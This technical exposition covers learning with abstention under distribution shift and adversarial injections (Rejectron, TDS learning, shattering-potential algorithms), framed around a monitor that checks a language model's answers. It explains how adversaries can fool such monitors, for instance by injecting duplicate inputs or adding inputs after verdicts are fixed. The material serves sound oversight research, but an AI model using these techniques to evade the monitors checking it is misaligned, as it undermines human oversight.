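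The search first finds an interval around the cluster of 100, so the classifier abstains there. In the next round, no interval can contain more than five of the remaining inputs, so the algorithm stops. The classifier answers 0 on the other 900 inputs, and at most five of those answers can be wrong. The unanimity rule would abstain on all 1,000, because each lies in some surviving interval. Rejectron ignores disagreements that affect only a few deployment inputs, which here make up nearly all of the disagreement region.

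Abstaining on the cluster also causes few abstentions on ordinary inputs. If the trusted inputs are spread evenly, a gap between neighbours contains about 0.1% of the distribution on average, and even the widest of the 1,001 gaps probably contains less than 1%.

### Why the rate is the square root of $d/n$

The bound on wrong answers in the batch follows from the stopping condition. The true rule fits all the trusted labels, so it is among the rules searched. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs it still answers, the true rule would disagree with it on every input $h$ got wrong, and the search would have continued. The bound holds for any batch, whoever chose it.

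The bound on abstentions uses the fact that the classifier never abstains on a trusted input, since all the rules involved agree there. Consider $n$ new inputs from $P$ alongside the $n$ trusted ones. On these $2n$ inputs, a class of VC dimension $d$ produces at most $(2n)^d$ different labellings. The abstention region depends on $h$ and at most $1/\varepsilon$ other rules, so it can take at most $(2n)^{2d/\varepsilon}$ forms on these inputs. For any one form, the chance that it contains many of the new inputs but none of the trusted ones is tiny, because each input is equally likely to be in either half. Adding up these chances shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the abstention rate on new inputs from $P$ is at most

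$$\frac1n\left(\frac{2d}{\varepsilon}\log_2(2n)+\log_2\frac1\delta\right).$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ allows fewer errors but more rounds, and more rounds allow a more complicated abstention region. Setting the error and abstention bounds roughly equal gives

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{n}}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

For intervals, with 10,000 trusted inputs and 10,000 deployment inputs, each bound is about 7.6% and holds with 95% probability. When deployment inputs come from the trusted distribution, the earlier bound on the error rate of a classifier that always answers is about 0.7% for the same number of labels. For inputs from $Q$ outside the batch, the rate is of the same order but the constants are larger.

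Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the square root for every class. Suppose exactly one of 10,000 inputs is positive, $P$ is uniform over all of them, and the learner has 1,250 trusted labels. $Q$ is uniform over 100 inputs that include the positive one, and the learner knows which 100 they are. The trusted sample is probably missing about 88 of them, including the positive one. The learner can abstain on all 88, which make up 0.88% of $P$, or answer 0 on them and be wrong on 1% of $Q$. Answering 1 on them is far worse. With four times as many labels, the matching example has 40,000 inputs and a $Q$ spread over 200 of them, which only halves both figures.

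The batch guarantee also covers an adversary who knows the trusted inputs, the true rule, $h$ and the algorithm. The adversary starts with a batch drawn from $P$ and may replace any number of inputs before the learner decides where to abstain. With probability at least $1-\delta$, wrong answers make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon^*$ of the batch, and so do abstentions on inputs that the adversary left unchanged. If the adversary could add inputs after the learner had fixed its abstention region, it could search for an input that the learner answers wrongly and repeat it. The monitor must therefore withhold every verdict until the batch is complete. An online version, in which inputs arrive one at a time, needs different methods.

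### Why the learner has to see the deployment inputs

In the interval example, nothing in the trusted data distinguishes the gap with the cluster from the other 1,000 gaps. A learner that had to choose its abstention region without the batch could abstain in only a few gaps without breaking its guarantee about ordinary inputs, so it would have to answer in the rest. $Q$ could put all its inputs in one of those remaining gaps. The learner would then be wrong on every input if it answered 0 there and the true interval lay in that gap, or if it answered 1 there and the true interval lay elsewhere. So with intervals, no learner can meet both guarantees without unlabelled deployment inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that in the worst case the batch must contain on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ inputs.

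Their experiment with handwritten letters illustrates the same problem. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters. Half of an adversarial test set consisted of ordinary images. For the other half, they took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 nearly identical copies by slightly changing a single pixel. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from the training data alone when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary images and abstained on 21% of them. On the adversarial set it abstained on 24%, and the reported error rate was 76.78%. (That figure doesn't fit the abstention rates. They imply that just over half of its answers were on ordinary images, nearly all of them correct, so at most about 48% of its answers can have been wrong.)

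In a second test set, uppercase letters replaced the copies. SelectiveNet did well on this set, with an error rate of 0.81%, because uppercase letters look unlike the training data. No single copy looked unusual, so the copies could be detected only by how many there were.

Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier to tell training images from test images, and abstained on images it clearly identified as test images. On both test sets, some cut-offs for abstaining gave few errors and few abstentions on ordinary images. The method is a one-round simplification of a variant of Rejectron that chooses its abstention region without labels, so the experiment does not test the full algorithm. The theory does not cover the simplification. A classifier that separates the two sets of inputs can miss a cluster of test inputs if no rule in its class can isolate it.

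### Abstentions when the distributions are far apart

Both promises can hold while the classifier abstains on every deployment input. Suppose the trusted inputs are short answers to school-level questions and the batch contains only long proofs. A classifier that abstains on every proof but never on a short answer then keeps both promises, because it makes no errors on the batch and no abstentions on the trusted kind of input. No definition could rule this out, because the trusted labels may not determine the correct label of any proof.

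The classifier's abstention rate on $Q$ is at most its rate on $P$ plus the *total variation distance* between $P$ and $Q$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of inputs, so it is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The earlier limit of $L$ times the abstention rate on $P$ still applies to the deployment inputs whose density ratio is at most $L$.

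The limit from total variation can be very loose. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a classifier that decides whether mushrooms are edible. Its trusted data is spread evenly over 100 species, and the deployment data evenly over ten, nine of them familiar and one new. The total variation distance is 0.91, so the limit allows abstention on up to 91% of deployment inputs. But a classifier that abstains only on the new species would abstain on at most 10% of them.

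The paper also warns that abstentions may fall mostly on groups that are missing from the training data. It recommends collecting more diverse data in such cases, even if that costs more. The monitor could satisfy a PQ guarantee and still never label the long arguments that its operators most need checked.

### A price for each abstention

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, replace the two guarantees with a single loss. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, and an abstention has a fixed loss $\alpha$ below 1. The learner again fits a rule $h$ and sees the unlabelled batch, then picks a probability of abstaining on each deployment input to minimise its average loss under the worst rule in the version space. The learner can compute this worst case exactly because it depends only on the trusted labels and the batch.

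In the interval example with $\alpha=0.1$, the worst rule is an interval around whichever gap has the most expected errors. The learner benefits from abstaining more often in the cluster until the expected errors there fall to five, the number of inputs in each of the next twenty gaps. To reduce the maximum below five, it would have to abstain more in all 21 gaps, which would add an abstention penalty of 2.1 for each expected error it avoids. It therefore abstains on each input in the cluster with probability 95%.

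| Method | Expected abstentions | Expected errors in the worst case | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Unanimity rule | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Rejectron with $\varepsilon=1\%$ | 100 | 5 | 15 |
| Lowest worst-case cost | 95 | 5 | 14.5 |

Kalai and Kanade prove that the expected cost per input is at most

$$\alpha\,|P-Q|_{\mathrm{TV}}+\frac{2d\log_2(3n)}{n},$$

where the first term contains the total variation distance. For intervals with $n=10{,}000$, the second term is about 0.6%. If $\alpha=0.1$ and the distance is also 0.1, the whole bound is 1.6%. Without a shift, the bound falls at the usual rate of order $d/n$, up to a logarithm, instead of the square root. This does not contradict the lower bound for PQ learning, because the learner no longer has to limit its abstentions on $P$ separately. It only has to keep the total cost on $Q$ low. The result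 is an average, though. Kalai and Kanade show that a bound holding with high probability must allow an extra cost of order $\alpha/\sqrt n$.

The bound is of little use when errors are far worse than abstentions. If one wrong answer is as bad as 1,000 abstentions, $\alpha$ is 0.001, and abstaining on everything gives a loss of 0.1% per input. The bound's second term alone is six times that. For a monitor whose errors are that bad, this would be a reason to return to something like the unanimity rule.

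Both algorithms need a procedure that finds the rule with the fewest errors on arbitrary labelled data, and for many simple classes finding that rule is NP-hard. Kalai and Kanade avoid this problem for linear regression, where the labels are numbers and errors are squared. Their algorithm for this case runs in polynomial time, with a second term of order $\log n/\sqrt n$.

### Rejecting the whole batch

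In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) looked for a weaker goal that fast algorithms could reach. In their model, *TDS learning*, the learner sees the same data but must either reject the entire batch or accept it and answer on every input. If it accepts, its error rate on $Q$ must be at most $\varepsilon$. If $Q$ is the same as $P$, it must accept. Each requirement must hold with probability at least $1-\delta$.

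For thresholds, a TDS learner can count how many deployment inputs fall in the gap, which ran from 0.385 to 0.405 in the earlier example. If the deployment inputs are spread evenly between 0.90 and 1, none fall in the gap, and the learner can accept despite the large shift. If they are spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.45, 20% fall in the gap, and the learner rejects the whole batch when $\varepsilon$ is 5%. The unanimity rule would still answer the other 80% correctly.

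The definition allows a TDS learner to reject any batch from a different distribution, however harmless the shift. But detecting every difference between $P$ and $Q$ can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, so a useful test has to check only for differences that could cause errors.

Klivans and colleagues give such tests for several classes when the trusted inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution. For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, the learner estimates the boundary precisely and checks that few deployment inputs lie in the remaining disagreement region, much as in the threshold example. If the boundary can be anywhere and the trusted inputs are Gaussian in $k$ dimensions, this can take exponentially many samples, again because one label may be very rare.

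The solution depends on whether both labels appear in a sample of $k^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ inputs. If both do, the learner has enough information to locate the boundary. If every label is the same, the learner compares the *moments* (averages of products of coordinates) of the trusted and deployment inputs before giving that label everywhere. If all moments up to an order of about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ match, the rare label must be rare under $Q$ too, so the learner accepts. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the running time is polynomial in $k$.

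Some classes take much longer to learn in the TDS setting than without a shift. For convex sets under Gaussian inputs, ordinary learning takes about $2^{\sqrt k}$ time, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on $\varepsilon$, but Klivans and colleagues prove that TDS learning takes time exponential in $k$.

### Turning batch rejections into individual ones

Any PQ learner can be turned into a TDS learner. The TDS learner runs the PQ learner on the batch and accepts if the PQ learner abstains on less than, say, a $2\varepsilon$ fraction of the inputs. When $P$ and $Q$ are the same, the PQ learner abstains rarely enough to pass this test. When the test passes, answering on the abstained inputs too adds at most $2\varepsilon$ to the error rate.

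Building a PQ learner from a TDS learner seems much harder, because a TDS learner that rejects a batch gives no information about which inputs caused the problem. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) proves that it is possible for every class of rules with two labels. The proof converts a TDS learner that works for all distributions into a PQ learner whose running time is larger by at most a polynomial factor.

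If the TDS learner reliably accepts the batch, its rule satisfies both PQ guarantees without any abstentions. If it often rejects, its verdicts contain some information about how trusted and deployment inputs differ. Suppose the learner takes 100 unlabelled inputs and accepts 99% of the time when they all come from $P$ but only 49% of the time when they all come from $Q$. If we replace the trusted inputs with deployment inputs one at a time, the acceptance rate falls by 50 percentage points over 100 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by at least half a point. With the other 99 inputs fixed at suitable values, the verdict tests a single input, and trusted inputs pass slightly more often than deployment inputs.

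*Boosting* is the standard way to combine many weak tests into a strong one. It repeatedly reweights the inputs and finds a new weak test for the reweighted data. Here the TDS learner might accept the reweighted data. It then returns a rule instead of a new test, and that rule may be accurate only on the reweighted inputs and not on $Q$.

Klivans and colleagues therefore use the weak tests to sort inputs into regions, and run the TDS learner again on the trusted and deployment inputs within each region. The sorting of a region stops in one of three cases:

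- If the TDS learner accepts, the classifier uses its rule throughout the region.
- If the region contains almost none of $P$ compared with $Q$, the classifier abstains there.
- If the region contains almost none of $Q$ compared with $P$, the classifier gives an arbitrary answer.

Abstentions on $P$ are rare because they occur only in regions where inputs from $P$ rarely fall. Arbitrary answers cause few errors on $Q$ because they are given only where inputs from $Q$ rarely fall, and the accepted rules are accurate on the deployment inputs in their regions. If a batch mixed short answers with long proofs, the procedure could separate out the proofs and abstain only on them. It would be very slow in practice because the number of layers of tests is of order $m^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $m$ is the number of inputs the TDS learner uses. With $m=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=1\%$, that is already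 over four million layers.

### Hardness for linear classifiers, and a way around it

The equivalence is mainly useful for carrying hardness results from PQ learning over to TDS learning. Combined with a 2021 result on PQ learning, it implies that TDS learning of linear classifiers to accuracy $\varepsilon$ is at least as hard as ordinary learning of an intersection of about $1/\varepsilon$ linear classifiers, where an input is positive only if all of them label it positive. It is a long-standing open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for an intersection of even two. Klivans and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, under cryptographic assumptions, none exists for an intersection of polynomially many. Requiring a margin between the inputs and the boundary is unlikely to help.

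This hardness concerns computing time rather than labels, since Rejectron needs only about $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, up to logarithms. The unanimity rule for linear classifiers is easier to compute because it only has to check whether a boundary can separate the labelled points. Rejectron has to find the boundary that fits the trusted labels and contradicts $h$ on the most deployment inputs, so it must choose which of many conflicting labels to fit. The fast TDS algorithms for linear classifiers avoid this problem only by assuming that the trusted inputs follow a Gaussian or similar distribution.

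Klivans and colleagues also show that the hardness disappears if the learner can query the labels of inputs it chooses before the deployment batch arrives. Suppose the boundary passes through the origin, and let $w$ be the direction perpendicular to it. The learner draws random inputs from a Gaussian, queries their labels, negates the inputs labelled negative and averages them all. By symmetry, this average points approximately along $w$.

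If all inputs have length 1 and the estimate is within 0.1 of $w$, an input's estimated distance from the boundary is also within 0.1 of the true distance. The learner can therefore answer correctly on every input whose estimated distance is at least 0.2, which includes every input whose true distance is at least 0.3.

If the trusted inputs all lie much closer to the boundary than that, the algorithm rescales the space so that a reasonable share of them lies far enough away, learns to label that share, and repeats the process on the rest. In $k$ dimensions, each round learns to label at least about $1/(4k)$ of the remaining trusted inputs, so after about $4k\ln(2/\varepsilon)$ rounds, at most a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of the original trusted inputs is left. A deployment input goes through the same rounds, and the classifier abstains if none of them can label it.

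The result is stronger than PQ learning requires. With high probability over the queries, every answer the learner gives is correct, whatever the input, as in Rivest and Sloan's reliable learning. The learner also doesn't need the deployment batch. Abstentions are still rare only on inputs from $P$.

The queries are the main obstacle to using this method. The algorithm can query any point in the space, and earlier work proved that reliable learning takes exponentially many queries if they must stay within a bounded distance of the origin. For the monitor, the algorithm might choose a point that doesn't correspond to any answer a language model could write, so the experts would have nothing to check. The method also needs many labels. By the formula in the proof, estimating $w$ to within 0.1 with 95% probability in ten dimensions takes about 1.2 million queries.

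## Ordinary inputs mixed with adversarial ones

A monitor that must respond to each answer as it arrives cannot wait for a complete batch. Most of its inputs may be ordinary, while a few come from someone searching for answers the monitor will misjudge. Bounds for a fixed distribution do not cover this mixture, and bounds that hold for every sequence are as pessimistic as if all the inputs were hostile. Goel and colleagues designed their 2023 model for this case. In this online counterpart of PQ learning, the learner handles one input at a time and keeps receiving labels.

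### A stream with two hidden sources

At the start, the adversary picks a clean distribution and a true rule from the class. In each round, it decides whether to interfere before seeing what the clean draw would be. If it does not interfere, the learner receives a *clean input*, drawn independently from the clean distribution. If it does, the learner receives an *injected input*, which can be any input the adversary chooses. The learner is never told which kind of input it received. It answers or abstains, then sees the correct label, which follows the true rule for both kinds of input.

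A wrong answer counts as a mistake on any input, but an abstention counts against the learner only when the input is clean. The learner therefore knows how many mistakes it has made, but it never finds out which abstentions counted against it. The adversary may inject any number of inputs, even the whole stream.

The model allows useful bounds only if abstentions on injected inputs don't count toward the total. If they did, an adversary could make the total as large as the number of injected inputs by aiming all of them at a threshold learner's gap.

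*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* gives computer processors as a natural example. A processor can guess which way a program will branch and start work before it has evaluated the condition. A correct guess saves time, a wrong one wastes it, and abstaining means waiting. The processor should speed up ordinary programs but doesn't need to speed up hostile ones, as long as they don't cause many wrong guesses.

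The model is less suited to non-adversarial changes in the inputs. If the monitor's ordinary users move from short questions to long proofs, the proofs do not come from the clean distribution, so they count as injected. The monitor may then abstain on all of them without breaking its guarantee.

For thresholds, the unanimity rule makes no mistakes, and injected inputs can only narrow the gap. The adversary can influence when clean inputs arrive but not their values, so the earlier bound still applies, and the rule abstains on the $n$th clean input with probability at most $2/n$. In a stream of a million inputs, it therefore abstains on at most about 28 clean ones on average, however many inputs the adversary injects. A similar bound holds for every class with a finite star number.

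### Risking a mistake on intervals

The unanimity rule is too cautious for unions of intervals, which have an infinite star number. Suppose each candidate rule gives the label 1 on at most two intervals. The true rule gives 1 from 0.20 to 0.50 and from 0.700 to 0.701, and clean inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Until an input from the second interval arrives, the unanimity rule abstains on every new input, because one surrounded by 0s could lie in a very narrow second interval and one surrounded by 1s could lie in a very narrow gap between two intervals. It takes 1,000 clean draws on average to get an input from the second interval, and the adversary has no reason to inject one sooner.

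Goel and colleagues suggest a simple alternative. The learner compares the labels of the nearest labelled inputs on either side of the new one. If they match, it predicts that label, and otherwise it abstains. It can treat points below 0 or above 1 as labelled 0.

Each mistake places a 1 between two 0s or a 0 between two 1s, which adds two label changes along the line. A union of $k$ intervals has at most $2k$ label changes, so the learner makes at most $k$ mistakes on any sequence. It abstains on a clean input only if a true boundary lies between the two neighbours, and then that input is the nearest clean one to the boundary on its side. There are $2k$ boundaries with two sides each, so the chance of abstaining on the $n$th clean input is at most $4k/n$. (Goel and colleagues treat each interval as a single threshold, which gives half as many abstentions, but an interval has two ends.)

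With two intervals and a million inputs, this learner makes at most two mistakes and, on average, abstains on at most about 101 clean inputs. It can risk answering among the 0s because a wrong answer there would reveal where an interval is. To do the same for other classes, a learner needs a general measure of how much disagreement each possible label would leave.

### Shattering probabilities

Suppose for now that the learner knows the clean distribution, though not which inputs come from it. Replacing the class with a finite list of rules, as Plaut and colleagues do against smoothed adversaries, fails here because the rules on the list approximate the others only under the clean distribution. The adversary can inject inputs on which the best approximation is wrong, and soon no rule on the list may fit the labels.

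Goel and colleagues instead use *shattering probabilities*. The $k$-th shattering probability, $\rho_k(V)$, is the chance that the version space $V$ shatters $k$ inputs drawn independently from the clean distribution. For $k = 1$, this is the probability that a clean input falls in the disagreement region, which is the unanimity rule's abstention rate on clean inputs. If the class has VC dimension $d$, then $\rho_k(V) = 0$ whenever $k > d$.

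The higher probabilities can show progress that $\rho_1$ does not. Take the class of single intervals, with clean inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose 99 evenly spaced inputs, which divide the range into 100 equal gaps, all have label 0. Each new input lies in some surviving interval, so $\rho_1$ is still 100%. But the surviving intervals shatter two inputs only if both fall in the same gap, so $\rho_2$ is 1%.

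A new input arrives at 0.735. If its label is 0, $\rho_1$ stays at 100% and $\rho_2$ hardly changes. If its label is 1, the true interval must lie within a gap of width 0.01, so $\rho_1$ falls to 1% and $\rho_2$ to 0.005%. The learner should answer 0 because it will usually be right, and if it is wrong, nearly all the disagreement disappears.

The 2023 algorithm tracks one shattering probability at a time, starting with $\rho_d$. For each new input, it calculates the value $\rho_k$ would take under each possible label. It abstains if both values are at least 60% of the current one. Otherwise, it predicts the label that gives the larger value. Each mistake therefore reduces $\rho_k$ to less than 60% of its previous value. Once $\rho_k$ falls to $T^{-k}$, where $T$ is the length of the stream, the algorithm moves on to $\rho_{k-1}$. When it reaches $\rho_1$, it switches to the unanimity rule.

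It can take about $2k\ln T$ mistakes for $\rho_k$ to fall to $T^{-k}$. Summing over $k$ gives a total of order $d^2\log T$ mistakes, with at most $6d$ clean abstentions on average. Goel and colleagues conjectured that the mistakes grow only in proportion to $d$.

### One potential for all the shattering probabilities

Blanchard, Edelman and three co-authors proved this conjecture in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs*, a preprint from November 2026. Instead of following the shattering probabilities in turn, Blanchard and colleagues add them up in a single *potential*:

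$$\Theta_\beta(V)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\beta^k\rho_k(V).$$

Here $\rho_0(V)$ is 1 as long as any rule survives, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the learner chooses in advance. When an input $x$ arrives, let $V_0$ and $V_1$ be the surviving rules that label it 0 and 1. The learner abstains if $\Theta_\beta(V_0)$ and $\Theta_\beta(V_1)$ are both more than three quarters of $\Theta_\beta(V)$. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger potential. It updates the version space only after a mistake.

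The bound on mistakes follows from how far the potential can fall. Every shattering probability is at most 1, so the potential starts no higher than $1+\beta+\dots+\beta^d$, which is at most $(1+\beta)^d$. The true rule always survives, so the potential never drops below 1. After a mistake, the surviving rules are those with the smaller potential, which is at most three quarters of the old one. If the learner makes $M$ mistakes, then

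$$1\le\left(\tfrac34\right)^M(1+\beta)^d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M\le\frac{d\log(1+\beta)}{\log(4/3)}.$$

Like Littlestone's mistake bound, this guarantee holds on every sequence of inputs, but it depends on the VC dimension rather than the Littlestone dimension. It therefore covers thresholds, whose Littlestone dimension is infinite, and this is possible because the learner may abstain.

Abstentions do not lower the potential, so bounding them takes a separate argument. Let $A$ be a set of $k$ draws from the clean distribution. If $V_0$ or $V_1$ shatters $A$, then so does $V$. If both do, $V$ also shatters $A$ together with $x$, because it can give $x$ either label and still produce every labelling of $A$. Let $\sigma_k(V,x)$ be the probability that $V$ shatters $x$ together with $k$ clean draws. Averaging over $A$ gives

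$$\rho_k(V_0)+\rho_k(V_1)\le\rho_k(V)+\sigma_k(V,x).$$

Now multiply by $\beta^k$ and add up over $k$. If $S(x)$ stands for the total of the terms $\beta^k\sigma_k(V,x)$, the result is

$$\Theta_\beta(V_0)+\Theta_\beta(V_1)-\Theta_\beta(V)\le S(x).$$

When the learner abstains, the first two potentials add up to more than $1.5\,\Theta_\beta(V)$, so $S(x)$ must be more than $0.5\,\Theta_\beta(V)$. For a clean input this is unlikely. A clean $x$ is just one more draw from the clean distribution, so the average of $\sigma_k(V,x)$ is $\rho_{k+1}(V)$. No version space shatters more than $d$ inputs, so the average of $S(x)$ is

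$$\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\beta^k\rho_{k+1}(V)=\frac1\beta\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta^j\rho_j(V)\le\frac{\Theta_\beta(V)}{\beta}.$$

A quantity that is never negative and has an average of at most $\Theta_\beta(V)/\beta$ exceeds $\Theta_\beta(V)/2$ with probability at most $2/\beta$ (Markov's inequality). The learner therefore abstains on each clean input with probability at most $2/\beta$, and over $T$ inputs

$$\text{expected clean abstentions}\le\frac{2T}{\beta}.$$

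The adversary may choose its injected inputs based on everything that has happened so far, because the argument works for any version space and uses only the randomness of the next clean draw.

The table gives both bounds for a class of VC dimension 10 and a million inputs.

| $\beta$ | Most mistakes | Expected clean abstentions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 240 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 480 | 2 |
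| 100,000,000 | 640 | 0.02 |

With $\beta=T$, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and abstains on at most two clean inputs on average. The 2023 algorithm's bounds for the same case are about 1,500 mistakes and 60 clean abstentions. (Its theorem states $d^2\ln T$, or about 1,380 mistakes, but the sum in the proof comes to $(d^2+d-2)\ln T$.)

Learning a threshold is a simple example of how this learner decides whether to abstain. Suppose clean inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the gap runs from 0.35 to 0.60, and $\beta$ is a million. The potential is $1+0.25\beta$, or 250,001. For an input of 0.50, label 0 would leave a gap of 0.10 and a potential of 100,001, while label 1 would leave a gap of 0.15 and a potential of 150,001. Neither potential is above three quarters of 250,001, so the learner answers 1.

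For a gap of width $w$, the two possible potentials add up to $2+\beta w$, so both can exceed three quarters of $1+\beta w$ only if $\beta w$ is less than 1. The learner therefore abstains only when the gap is narrower than a millionth, and clean inputs hardly ever land in a gap that narrow.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a mistake does compared with an abstention. For thresholds, on a million inputs, this learner's bounds are 48 mistakes and two abstentions on clean inputs. The unanimity rule makes no mistakes and abstains on at most 28 clean inputs on average. If the monitor's wrong verdicts do much more harm than its abstentions, the unanimity rule is clearly better for thresholds. The potential is more useful for classes like intervals, where the unanimity rule may abstain on nearly everything.

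Knowing the clean distribution is also a demanding requirement. With $d=10$ and a million inputs, the 2023 algorithm has to check whether $\rho_{10}$ has fallen to $10^{-60}$. Edelman and Goel (2026) point out in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that estimating such probabilities directly would take $T^{O(d)}$ samples. Computing the potential also typically takes time exponential in $d$, and Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists.

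### A clean block hidden in a tree

A learner that doesn't know the clean distribution cannot match these bounds. Edelman and Goel proved this in February 2026 using a class of VC dimension 1 for which the total number of mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs must grow at least like $\sqrt T$.

The inputs in their class are the nodes of a tree. Each candidate rule corresponds to one path down from the root, and labels the nodes on that path 1 and all others 0. No two nodes can be shattered. If neither lies below the other, they can't both have label 1, and if one does lie below the other, the lower one can't have label 1 while the upper one has label 0.

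For a stream of a million inputs, let every node have 1,000 children. The adversary picks a random path and divides the stream into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs. In the first block, every input is a random child of the root. Only one of these 1,000 children is on the path and has label 1. In each later block, the inputs are random children of the next node on the path. The adversary then picks one block at random to be clean. The clean distribution is the one that produced that block's inputs, and every input in the other 999 blocks is injected.

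The stream looks the same whichever block is clean, so the learner can't tell which one it is. Suppose a child appears for the first time, before the child with label 1 has appeared in that block. If the learner abstains, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the block is clean and the abstention counts. If it answers either 0 or 1, there is at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the answer is wrong. Each of these inputs therefore adds at least 0.001 to the expected total of mistakes and clean abstentions.

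On average, about 430 inputs in each block are of this kind, and the rest are repeats or arrive after the child with label 1. The whole stream has about 430,000 such inputs, so the expected total is at least about 430. Labels from earlier blocks don't help, because the adversary chooses each step of the path independently.

A learner that knew the clean distribution would recognise the clean block and could abstain throughout the others without penalty. By the bounds for a known distribution, 48 mistakes and two clean abstentions are enough for every class of VC dimension 1. Knowing the distribution therefore reduces the total from order $\sqrt T$ to order $\log T$.

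Changing the shape of the tree makes one kind of error less frequent than the other. With 100 children per node and 10,000 blocks of 100 inputs, a learner that abstains on every doubtful input makes about 44 clean abstentions on average, whereas one that answers 0 on all of them makes about 6,300 mistakes. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) uses a related tree to prove the general tradeoff. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, an oblivious adversary can force either mistakes of order $T^\alpha$ or clean abstentions of order $T^{1-\alpha}$.

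### Why duplicates defeat estimates from the stream

A learner that does not know the input distribution can estimate $\rho_1$ from past inputs. It removes each labelled input in turn and checks whether the remaining labels determine the removed one. If all the inputs are clean, the share of inputs whose labels are not determined this way is a fair estimate of $\rho_1$. The same method works for $\rho_k$, with the learner removing $k$ inputs at a time.

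An adversary can make this estimate far too low by injecting copies of an input. In the threshold example with labels at 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90, removing either 0.35 or 0.60 leaves its label undetermined, so the estimate is two in four, or 50%. If the adversary injects 96 copies of 0.35, removing any one of them leaves its label determined by the others. Only 0.60 still counts, so the estimate falls to one in 100, or 1%. The gap between 0.35 and 0.60 is unchanged, however, and a quarter of evenly spread clean inputs would still fall inside it.

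The learner can't solve this by deleting duplicates, because the adversary could inject slightly different inputs with the same effect. The learner doesn't know which inputs are clean, so it has no representative sample to estimate from.

The first successful algorithms for an unknown distribution did not use estimates. Goel and colleagues gave one for rectangles, such as Blumer and colleagues' "medium build". Suppose the people with label 1 so far have heights from 160 to 180 cm and weights from 60 to 80 kg. The next person is 185 cm tall and weighs 70 kg, and the earlier labels don't determine this person's label. The learner counts the earlier people with heights between 180 and 185 cm. If there are at least $a$ of them, it answers 0. Otherwise, it abstains.

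If the answer is wrong, the rectangle grows to include all those heights, so none of them can support another wrong answer in the same way. Each person can support a wrong answer at most twice, once by height and once by weight, so the learner makes at most about $2T/a$ mistakes. An adversary can still cause mistakes, but it needs enough inputs for each one.

To bound the clean abstentions, Goel and colleagues call an input *attackable* if any set of injected inputs could make the learner abstain on it. The number of attackable inputs in a clean sample is at most roughly proportional to $a$, and each of the first $n$ clean inputs is equally likely to come last. The chance of abstaining on the $n$th is therefore at most of order $a/n$. With $a$ close to $\sqrt T$, mistakes and clean abstentions both grow like $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. Goel and colleagues proved a similar result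 for every class of VC dimension 1.

Edelman and Goel extended this approach to linear classifiers in the plane, with a total of order $T^{2/3}$ up to logarithms. Their learner uses small sets of labelled examples that certify the label of another input. Earlier work had shown that without abstentions, an attacker who adds only correctly labelled examples can prevent reliable learning of these classifiers. That attacker can use many inputs to cause an error on a single test input. In the injection model, this counts as only one error, as long as the learner handles the injected inputs well.

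### From $T^{3/4}$ to $\sqrt T$ against oblivious adversaries

Yu and Blanchard found the first algorithm that works for every class of finite VC dimension. It handles an *oblivious adversary*, which decides before the stream begins which inputs to inject and when. The algorithm runs many learners in parallel, each treating a different selection of past inputs as clean. At least one selection is clean, and a procedure based on boosting combines the learners so that the result is nearly as good as the learner using that selection.

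For any $\alpha$ up to 1/3, this algorithm makes on the order of $T^{3\alpha}$ mistakes and abstains on the order of $d^2T^{1-\alpha}$ times on clean inputs, up to logarithmic factors. Setting $\alpha=1/4$ makes both grow like $T^{3/4}$. For a million inputs, $T^{3/4}$ is about 32,000 and the lower bound's $\sqrt T$ is 1,000, so a wide gap remained between the upper and lower bounds.

Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap in November by replacing the estimates used in earlier methods with a count. They call a set of past inputs shattered if every labelling of it is consistent with the labels of all the other past inputs. A shattered set of $k$ inputs has weight $\beta^k$, and the new potential is the total weight of all shattered sets. For the threshold labels at 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90, the shattered sets are the empty set, $\{0.35\}$ and $\{0.60\}$, so the potential is $1+2\beta$. The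 learner uses the same three-quarters test as before.

Copies still change this potential, but neither bound requires it to estimate anything accurately. The mistake bound relies on how fast the potential can grow. When a new labelled input arrives, each shattered set either excludes it and was already shattered, or consists of the new input and a set that was already shattered. The potential therefore grows by at most a factor of $1+\beta$ per round. A mistake reduces it to at most three quarters of its previous value, and it can't fall below 1, so the learner makes at most about $3.5\,\beta T$ mistakes over $T$ rounds when $\beta$ is small.

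To bound the number of abstentions, note that the order of the labelled inputs doesn't affect the potential, so we can treat any past input as if it had come last. The learner would have abstained on it only if the shattered sets containing it have more than about $\beta/2$ of the total weight. Each shattered set has at most $d$ inputs, so the sum of these weights over all inputs is at most $d$ times the total weight. Therefore, at most about $2d/\beta$ of the inputs could have caused an abstention by coming last.

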